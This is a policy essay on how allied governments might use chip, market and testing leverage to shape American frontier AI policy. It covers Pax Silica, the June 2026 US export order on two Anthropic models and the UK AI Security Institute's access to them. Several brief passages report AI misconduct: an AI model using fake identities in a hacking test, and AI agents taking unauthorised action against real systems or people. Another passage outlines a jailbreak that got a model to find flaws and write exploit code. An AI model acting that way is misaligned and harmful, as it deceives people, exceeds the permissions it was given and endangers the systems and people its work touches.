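Washington has since tried to get its suppliers to coordinate in advance. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that supply the AI industry with chips, minerals, energy or money. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, complained in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America's opponents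 were exploiting supply chains and that "dependency is being used as a leash". Members recognised in the *Pax Silica Declaration* that a reliable supply chain was "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

The Netherlands, which had the most to offer, did not sign Pax Silica at its launch. It joined in June 2026 with Germany, Greece and the EU, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). By then the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics have called it unfocused and non-binding and questioned the absence of Canada and Mexico.

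IANS reported that Helberg argued at that month's summit that countries should specialise and work with trusted partners instead of trying to control every layer of the technology at home. Chatham House also advises middle powers with industrial strengths to specialise, but its reason is that being indispensable gives them influence. A government could follow both pieces of advice by building the same factory, and they would conflict only when it considered interrupting the factory's supply.

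On 15 November 2026 some members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. The ten signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The *Financial Times* counted nine, a figure repeated in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), but the State Department also listed Singapore. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon.

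The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, from chip components to ports and power grids. They promised to protect these from theft, disruption and hostile control, and proposed five working groups to settle the details. They did not adopt a shared list of controlled technologies or binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Even so, some EU governments worried that the American terms were broad enough to restrict their own technology policy. Funding may also be limited. The State Department had announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica in March, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that the department had spent any of the money.

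A signatory could still lawfully refuse to supply American companies. But it would look hypocritical, because the signatories also agreed on the importance of dealing with economic coercion and supply disruptions. Washington could say the ally was doing exactly what the group had accused China of.

The accord may also help the United States depend less on its allies. According to InternetUA, Helberg said it would make it easier to share information about parts of the supply chain that need more than one source. He was talking about dependence on China, but a thorough survey would also identify the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints. In return, the suppliers get regular meetings with American officials. Those meetings could be valuable if the suppliers bring a request of their own, which is easier to make before they have handed over the information.

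### Access to the European market

The EU's strongest asset is its customers. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or order it to withdraw a model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion.

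The law already influences American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No other ally has as much influence over American developers. Anyone selling the most powerful models in Europe is already legally required to do much of the testing and reporting that an ally might ask Washington to require.

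American officials have strongly resisted foreign regulation of technology. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his trade office threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral, the French AI developer, among the possible targets. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Helberg told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

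The EU did soften the Act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Washington welcomed lighter rules, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. The postponement therefore doesn't prove American threats worked. It also left in place the duties that matter most for frontier AI, which apply to the most powerful models.

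The Act has two weaknesses as leverage. A developer can keep a new model out of Europe, as Meta has done with some of its models, and European businesses would then fall behind competitors that had it. Developers can also use a powerful model internally, for example to speed up their own research, and European law has little power over a model that runs in an American data centre and has no European users. Chatham House adds that EU members still rely overwhelmingly on large American companies for cloud services and frontier models, so Europe has a lot to lose in a long dispute.

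### Sites, money, people and tests

Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and American developers have struggled to get enough of all three at home. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and obtained access to advanced American models and a large data centre project in return. It negotiated before the terms were set. A host has less bargaining power once the data centre is built, because it wants the jobs and tax revenue, and the developer can often move its work to another site. But the host keeps legal authority over what happens on its territory, so a country with spare electricity, such as Norway or Canada, could write inspection or reporting duties into the permit.

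Capital gives allied countries less leverage than its size suggests. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. If it sold them, other investors would buy them and the companies would lose no cash. New investment matters more. The Japanese company SoftBank is among OpenAI's biggest investors, but its plans depend on OpenAI's success, not on the Japanese government's foreign policy. Japan has also already promised much of its public money. Its 2025 trade agreement commits it to invest $550 billion in the United States, in projects that the American president selects, and the United States may raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund them.

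Allied countries have trained many of the field's best researchers, but a democracy can't forbid them to work for Americans. Britain had a better chance to keep some influence in 2014, when Google bought the London company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Ministers saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British technology, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss. Britain has since given itself the power to block such purchases, which could help if a foreign company tries to buy a similar lab. Britain could also regulate DeepMind's work in London, though Google could respond by doing the most sensitive work in California.

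Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best government expertise in testing frontier models. Its work helps developers by finding dangers they have missed. But it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, and this arrangement proved fragile when the institute later lost access. American developers can also hire private testers or use the American government's. Testing expertise gives others a reason to listen to an ally, but if the ally withheld it, the main effect would be that the ally itself learned less.

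### What an ally could actually use

Access to the European market is the most usable of these assets. The Commission already has the legal powers, it can start with a request for information and work up to a fine, and the pressure falls on the companies that build the models. A ban on lithography machines has none of these advantages. It would hit Taiwanese and Korean companies first, cost the Dutch billions before it affected American AI, and give Washington a reason to retaliate and an easy way to do it.

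The chip chokepoints still give allied suppliers some protection. If Washington cut the Netherlands off from American chips or models, the Dutch would have much less to lose by stopping deliveries, so their threat to do so would become more believable. American officials know this, which gives them a reason not to go that far. Suppliers could also make smaller demands. The Dutch government could, for instance, make an export licence depend on the buyer reporting how many AI chips it makes, which would irritate Washington but hardly be worth a trade war. Japan and Germany could do something similar, and Washington would find it harder to single out one government if they acted together. South Korea and Taiwan are the least likely to join, since both face armed neighbours and want American protection.

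A new data centre site or a promise of new investment gives a government leverage for the few months before the contract is signed. Shares, researchers and testing skill give it almost none, because it either can't withhold them or would hurt mainly itself by trying.

The United States is becoming less dependent on its allies in most of the chip supply chain. TSMC is adding factories in Arizona, Micron is expanding, and American firms are selling alternatives to Japanese materials. The leverage the Dutch have through ASML will probably last longest, but they will find it harder to use as other supplier countries become easier to replace.

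## What allies depend on, and how access has been withheld

An American order can take effect much faster than any measure by an allied supplier. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take at least a year to reduce the supply of American compute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and by the end of that night every American ally had lost access to the company's two best models.

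### Chips, cloud services and models

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 went there and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Measures of location and ownership can differ, because a Microsoft data centre in Sweden is in Europe but American-owned.

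Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, projects that European capacity will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year.

An ally that depends on American chips has the most time to react if Washington stops selling them, because the chips it already has keep working for years. A ban only stops it from adding more or replacing old ones. Washington came close to rationing chips in January 2025, when Joe Biden's outgoing administration published a rule that exempted 18 close partners and capped sales to most other countries. The capped countries included Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, all NATO members. Donald Trump's administration scrapped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

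Cloud services are easier to interrupt, since the provider owns the computers and can close a customer's account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

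Models are the easiest dependency to withdraw. A company that uses Anthropic's models sends requests to a data centre and receives answers, but never holds the weights. Running the models in a local data centre doesn't protect access. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, it asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

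### Protection, intelligence and military software

The United States cannot easily use its military protection as a threat in a dispute over AI, because withdrawing it from one ally would frighten the others. It suspended its guarantee to New Zealand only after an open dispute over warship visits. But an ally that fears abandonment may avoid a dispute altogether, without anyone outside its government knowing.

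Intelligence is easier to withhold for a short time. In March 2025, after Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. The satellite company Maxar also disabled Ukrainian accounts on an American government imagery service. Washington resumed sharing when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine was unusually vulnerable because it was at war and is not a treaty ally, but this is still the clearest recent case of Washington suspending a digital service to change a partner's policy.

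Allied forces also use weapons that need American software. Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Japan and Australia all fly the F-35 fighter, which needs regular updates to recognise new enemy radars and missiles. American officials deny that the aircraft has a remote off switch. Without updates it would keep flying but become steadily less effective. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, an AI system for analysing battlefield data, from the American company Palantir. If a supplier or the American government withdraws the model inside such a system, a headquarters loses more when it has given the system more of its work.

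### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first gave an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which could help attackers as much as defenders. Organisations in more than 15 countries were soon using it to check their own systems (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The Canadian government got access in early June (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Anthropic offered it to the EU at about the same time, after weeks of negotiation.

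On 9 June the company released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, went on general sale.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his letter required a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person in the United States access to it. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*,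 2026).

The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked the company to pause the release, without success. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks.

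Allied governments were angry that Washington had treated them no differently from its adversaries. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Politicians who agree on little else, such as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France, called for Europe to build its own AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

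Keir Starmer's British government asked for an exemption. One source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. At the G7 summit in France, which opened on 15 June, several delegations talked to Lutnick about guaranteeing access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. French president Emmanuel Macron raised the idea with other leaders and the heads of the AI companies two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

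The allies could reasonably object to a restriction that singled out foreigners. But they were also asking Washington to lift a safety restriction on a frontier model, which was awkward for governments that wanted more safety rules for AI.

### Why the models came back

Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

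In the meantime, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and compute for their research. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

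Allied pressure probably contributed little. The first relaxation left the allies out, and the second gave them no special status. Trump softened towards Anthropic after meeting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The allies may have helped by providing the occasion for that meeting, but the settlement was between Anthropic and the US government.

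Allies also had trouble finding anyone in Washington to lobby. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that a letter like Lutnick's does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Allies have most of their friends in State and Defense, so the route Keohane described, through a sympathetic department, is much harder to use when Commerce can act alone.

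### Britain's testers in September

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In July it reported that Mythos 5 had used fake identities during a hacking test, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

Early in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. In its announcement, the company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to add others.

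A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to secure American systems first. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes one official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Fable 5 before its launch, unless the policy began only after the June order.

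The order of testing matters because time is short. Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government their models up to 30 days before release. If American officials used all 30 days and the British had to wait for them, the institute would get a model on the day the public did. It could still publish useful research, but it could not warn the developer in time to fix a fault before release, and British agencies would have no head start in protecting their systems. The developer could delay the release for British tests, but it would lose sales.

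Britain would also lose influence. Other governments listen to the institute partly because it has seen models they have not. Its testers might hesitate to publish embarrassing results if a foreign government could end their access, though nothing suggests they have softened any results so far.

Washington soon reversed the request. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British government confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for this. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

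Narayan secured access in less than three weeks, after Starmer had failed to get it in June. Narayan's request was much narrower, covering one agency whose work the American companies already found useful. The administration was also becoming more interested in safety for its own reasons. Two days before the *Telegraph* report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Lobbying probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much. The institute's access still depends on the companies' consent and on Washington not objecting again.

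### Were the allies the target?

Neither act looks like an attempt to change an ally's policy. City AM reported that the aim in June was to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them. The company and the administration were already fighting over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials had never mentioned this to it (Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*).

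The US government restricted Americans' access as well. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners that June, reportedly at the government's request. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

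The June order probably singled out foreigners because export law was the easiest power to use. Ten days earlier, Trump had made pre-release testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). When Anthropic refused to pause, officials had no ordinary procedure for stopping a domestic release, but they could require a licence for exports.

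The September request fits the same pattern, repeating officials' June argument that the government should secure American systems before others saw a new model. No evidence connects the request to the institute's critical findings in July, although those findings might suggest retaliation.

Neither episode shows that an ally loses access by asking for safety rules. But an ally can lose access over a dispute in which it had no part, as Britain did with Fable 5. New Zealand, by contrast, was punished for its own decision to turn away the ship.

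Washington could also use the same power deliberately. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He meant this as a warning to developers, but a similar letter could name a single country. That would disrupt the United States less than the June order did, because Anthropic could block customers by country without checking anyone's nationality, and American users would keep their access. Ukraine's experience in 2025 suggests this administration might be willing to try it.

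### What it would cost to depend less

A promise of guaranteed access, such as the "trusted partners" idea discussed at the G7, is the quickest and cheapest remedy because it needs no new data centres and governments could agree on a statement in weeks. But a statement would not have stopped Lutnick's letter. A legal exemption for named allies would offer more protection. In September 2024, the United States exempted Australia and Britain from licences for much of their trade in defence equipment under AUKUS, a security pact the three countries had announced almost three years earlier. An exemption for AI models might take less time, but a later administration could revoke it, and Washington would probably expect something in return.

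Open-weight models give allies access that Washington cannot revoke, because a government can download the published weights and run them on its own computers for as long as it likes. The main expense is hardware. In 2025 analysts commonly put the cost of an AI data centre at around $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so a 10-megawatt site with several thousand chips would cost about $400 million. A government could set one up within a year or two, or rent machines from a local company sooner.

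The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, and most are Chinese. The gap matters less for routine work. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique. A government that chose a Chinese model would still have to check it for hidden faults and explain the choice to a patron that wants its partners to pick sides. Open weights also make restraint harder, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

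Developing home-grown suppliers would solve more of the problem but take much longer. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. More money alone would not be enough, because Europe also lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them, as The Decoder noted.

The cloud market shows how hard it is to catch up. European providers more than tripled their revenue at home between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, and their share fell from 29 per cent to 15. On 3 June, nine days before the American order, the European Commission proposed a package that includes a new chips law and a four-level scale for rating a cloud service's independence from foreign control, according to DigiconAsia. Such laws are slow to pass, and the EU AI Act took more than three years from its proposal.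 Governments can act sooner as customers by moving their most sensitive work to local providers, though those providers would still run American-designed chips.

Building large-scale domestic compute is the slowest and most expensive remedy. Europe 2031 considers what it would take to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. It projects about 370 gigawatts worldwide by then, so Europe would need about 56 gigawatts. Current plans would give it 21 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the other 35 would cost about $1.4 trillion. Even if Europe had decided on this in 2026, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031.

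Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a large share of the world's compute. This is plausible if American developers come to depend on data centres in Europe, and if European governments are prepared to take over or shut down those data centres in a dispute. Without that willingness, American companies, which may own much of the new capacity, could stop serving their best models from it whenever Washington ordered them to.

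For most allies, the sensible first purchase is a small reserve of publicly owned compute, enough to run a well-tested open-weight model for hospitals, tax offices and military headquarters. The model would be less capable than a frontier model, and the reserve would give the ally no leverage over Washington. But the June interruption lasted less than three weeks, and a government that can keep essential services running for longer than that has less reason to concede in the first few days.

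## Choosing what to ask for: access, safety rules or limits

An ally with some computers of its own can withstand a short cutoff, but it must still decide what to bargain for. It could ask Washington for guaranteed access to American models, for safety rules such as testing before release, or for limits on what American developers may build. It can rarely press for all three, because each request draws on the same leverage. If the Dutch government threatened to withhold lithography machines and then settled the dispute, it could hardly make the same threat a month later over something else.

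Asking for access also conflicts with asking for limits. A country whose banks and hospitals rely on the newest American models has less reason to want the next one delayed, and a government that has just won guaranteed access will be reluctant to ask the seller to slow down.

### AI beside the banned weapons

The earlier bans give some idea of which request is most likely to succeed. The last column of the table lists what the restrained state could use instead of what was banned.

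| Request | States with the technology | What the state gives up | Detecting a breach | Visible victims | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End atmospheric nuclear tests (1963) | Four | One way of testing | Easy from far away | Few, but wide fear of fallout | Underground tests |
| Ban landmines (1997) | More than 100 | A cheap weapon, seldom decisive | Fairly easy after use, hard for hidden stocks | About 26,000 a year | Munitions that a soldier sets off |
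| Ban cluster munitions (2008) | About 90 | A weapon useful against scattered targets | Fairly easy after use, hard for hidden stocks | Many, as in Lebanon in 2006 | Shells with a single warhead |
| Guarantee access to AI models | Two at the frontier | The freedom to cut allies off | Easy, since customers notice at once | None, though a cutoff hurts businesses | None needed |
| Adopt AI safety rules | Two at the frontier | Some time and secrecy | Easy for models on sale, hard for internal ones | Some, with causes often in dispute | None needed |
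| Limit AI development | Two at the frontier | Possibly a decisive advantage | Hard | Mostly in the future | Less capable models |

Frontier AI differs most from mines and cluster munitions in how few states have it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that American and Chinese developers build most of the most capable models. More countries build models below that level. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, according to official figures that Brookings cites, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. But a limit on frontier models would restrain almost nobody unless Washington or Beijing accepted it.

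Limits on AI look more like the nuclear test ban, in that few states are involved and the stakes are high. Kennedy and Khrushchev could sign in 1963 because both sides could detect explosions in the air and keep testing underground. A limit on AI development has neither advantage so far. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer that has to stop at a certain level of ability also has no other way to reach the next one.

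An ally that wants a limit should therefore target an activity that outsiders can observe and developers can do without, as atmospheric tests were for nuclear powers. The closest match is probably releasing a model that no outside tester has examined. Everyone can see when a model goes on sale, and under such a limit the developer could still build it.

Supporters of limits also find it harder to point to victims than landmine campaigners did, because landmine survivors could travel to a conference and speak. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but it covers very different systems and harms. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. These cases are much closer to what worries supporters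 of limits, but logs of them are unlikely to move voters as photographs of injured children did.

### Five premises

The case that allies can move Washington depends on five claims:

1. Allies supply something that the United States would find hard to replace.
2. They can act together.
3. Washington would believe their threat.
4. Washington would sooner concede than retaliate.
5. American restraint would not simply hand the lead to China.

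An ally that wants limits needs all five claims, but one that wants access doesn't need the claim about China, because selling models to allies doesn't slow American developers.

The claim about supply is true for now, at least of Dutch lithography machines, but controlling supply does not guarantee influence. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj points out that ASML, which makes the machines, is as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope for, yet it has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no influence. guywj proposes pooling chokepoints, adding Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy and British expertise to the Dutch machines.

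Pooling their leverage would take more unity than allied middle powers have shown. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. In September 2026, 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), but signing a joint statement does not involve withholding anything. Less than two weeks later, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among 16 countries that endorsed an American plan to use "Super Intelligence" in science, as IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported. A government can consistently support both, but these three, which supply the chip industry with mirrors, photoresist and memory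 respectively, evidently did not want to distance themselves from Washington.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a frontier model of the allies' own would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably take part, and expects Washington to draw members away one at a time, perhaps by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. Washington would make the same offers to members of a coalition that withheld supplies.

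Washington would have good reason to doubt a threat to cut off chip equipment completely. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". Brookings advises them not to treat their supply positions as leverage at all. Smaller threats, such as a new reporting condition on export licences, are easier to believe because carrying them out would do the ally little harm. Desperation would also make a threat believable. Leicht warns that middle powers might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly enough for them, but by then they may have less to withhold.

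Washington also has many ways to retaliate, most of them unrelated to AI. Brookings expects that it could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage an independent coalition. In an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Leicht added intelligence sharing and help for Ukraine. He also recalled that American negotiators brought food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain in December 2025. Strategists call this escalation dominance, the ability to keep raising the stakes in areas where the other side is weaker. This advantage may not last. *Network and Structural Power* (Drezner, 2026) identifies four trends that are weakening American leverage, but an ally that wants a rule in 2027 still has to deal with the leverage the United States has now.

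The fourth claim is therefore false as a general rule, though it is sometimes true of small requests. Washington restored British testers' access to new models within three weeks, but it gave up almost nothing by doing so. It would have far more reason to fight a limit on its most important industry.

### Would China take the lead?

American officials will cite China as a reason to oppose almost any restraint. Zhuang (2026), writing with Matt Sheehan, reports in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown. But people in China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical rather than flatly opposed. That leaves some room for an agreement, though it doesn't show that Beijing would stop if Washington did.

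The length of the restraint matters at least as much as Chinese opinion. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. A rule that held back each American release for 30 days of testing would be shorter than that lead, and developers could keep working during the tests. A halt of a year or more would be longer than the lead, so China could catch up unless it halted too. The objection that China would catch up is therefore weak against most safety rules but strong against a long limit on the United States alone.

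*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a state acts against its own interest when it pauses work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant fields. If nobody could control such a system, a state would gain nothing by building it first. If somebody could, the first to build it might gain an enormous advantage, and pausing would look foolish. Sceptics of a pause point to Alibaba, the Chinese company whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

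Officials who expect to control superintelligence will treat an ally's threat to withhold chips as one more obstacle to winning. To change their minds, the ally needs evidence of danger, which is a good reason to ask for testing before asking for a limit.

### When a threat is worth carrying out

Suppose that an ally has made a threat and Washington has refused to move. The ally should carry it out only if:

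*added chance of success × value of the rule > lost trade + retaliation*

In an example with invented figures, the rule is worth 100 to the ally, which loses 10 in trade and 7 through American retaliation if it presses for the rule, a total of 17. If acting alone raises the chance of getting the rule by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 10, and the ally should back down. If acting jointly with others raises the chance by 30 points, the expected gain is 30, and it should go ahead. The ally breaks even when the chance rises by 17 points.

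The benefit of an ally's threat is only the amount by which it raises the chance that the patron adopts the rule. If Washington was already 20 per cent likely to adopt it and the threat raises that to 30 per cent, the ally has gained 10 percentage points. Governments are likely to overestimate this gain when a patron is already changing its mind, because they will credit their own pressure with the whole result.

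If carrying out a threat would leave an ally worse off, Washington can work that out too and will ignore the threat, so the ally shouldn't make it.

The calculation also explains why coalitions fall apart. Suppose six allies each contribute five of the 30 points. A member that drops out loses five points, worth 5, and saves 17. Each member would therefore rather leave the work to the others, even before Washington offers it anything. The allies could solve this by each promising to act only if all six do. One refusal would then lose all 30 points, so joining would make sense.

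Once the action has begun, however, each member again gains by leaving, so a coalition needs some penalty for doing so. For his frontier-model project, Leicht suggests that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure early, in a form they can't take back. An equivalent for a supply ban is harder to find, because a government can end the ban by signing an export licence.

These numbers depend on what the allies ask for. Access might be worth less than 100 to an ally, but Washington gives up little by granting it, so the chance of success is higher. A limit could be worth far more if the danger is as great as its supporters believe, but it would also provoke the harshest response. If each ally lost 40 to retaliation instead of 7, even a joint threat would not be worthwhile, because the expected gain of 30 would be smaller than the total loss of 50.

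### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks such threats usually fail. He also argues that AI safety advocates in middle powers should give up trying to influence American AI development at all, whether through regulation, treaties or pressure on supply.

Leicht's main reason is that foreign rules work best when they attract little political attention. European officials wrote their data-protection law at a low, technical level, and it was well entrenched by the time it met serious political resistance. But presidents and voters care about AI, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the American administration for help. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would want Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

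Leicht also thinks middle powers do harm by pressing for safety rules. American opponents can dismiss such rules as "European-style", leaving advocates in the United States to deny that they are importing foreign ideas. In the middle powers themselves, advocates who would use scarce leverage on a global cause look indifferent to the national interest. Leicht would have them work on defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and on keeping their economies from falling behind. He leaves open the possibility that middle powers might influence AI development later if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

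Schwab and colleagues took up this critique by examining what twenty governments (counting the EU as one) outside the two leading countries had enacted. Some of what they found supports Leicht. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no government outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues still conclude that governments can close gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on what to prohibit.

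Much depends on whether a foreign rule changes the model or only the paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe both possibilities. A developer could sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more documents. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide. This seems the likelier result, at least for testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability while testing for Europe will also know about it when it sells the model in America.

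The claim that foreign pressure backfires is harder to assess. Leicht gives no example of an American safety law that failed because Europeans supported it, and the landmine treaty helped American supporters of a ban, such as Senator Leahy. But the comparison is limited, because Leahy was not asking the United States to give up something it thought it needed to stay ahead of China.

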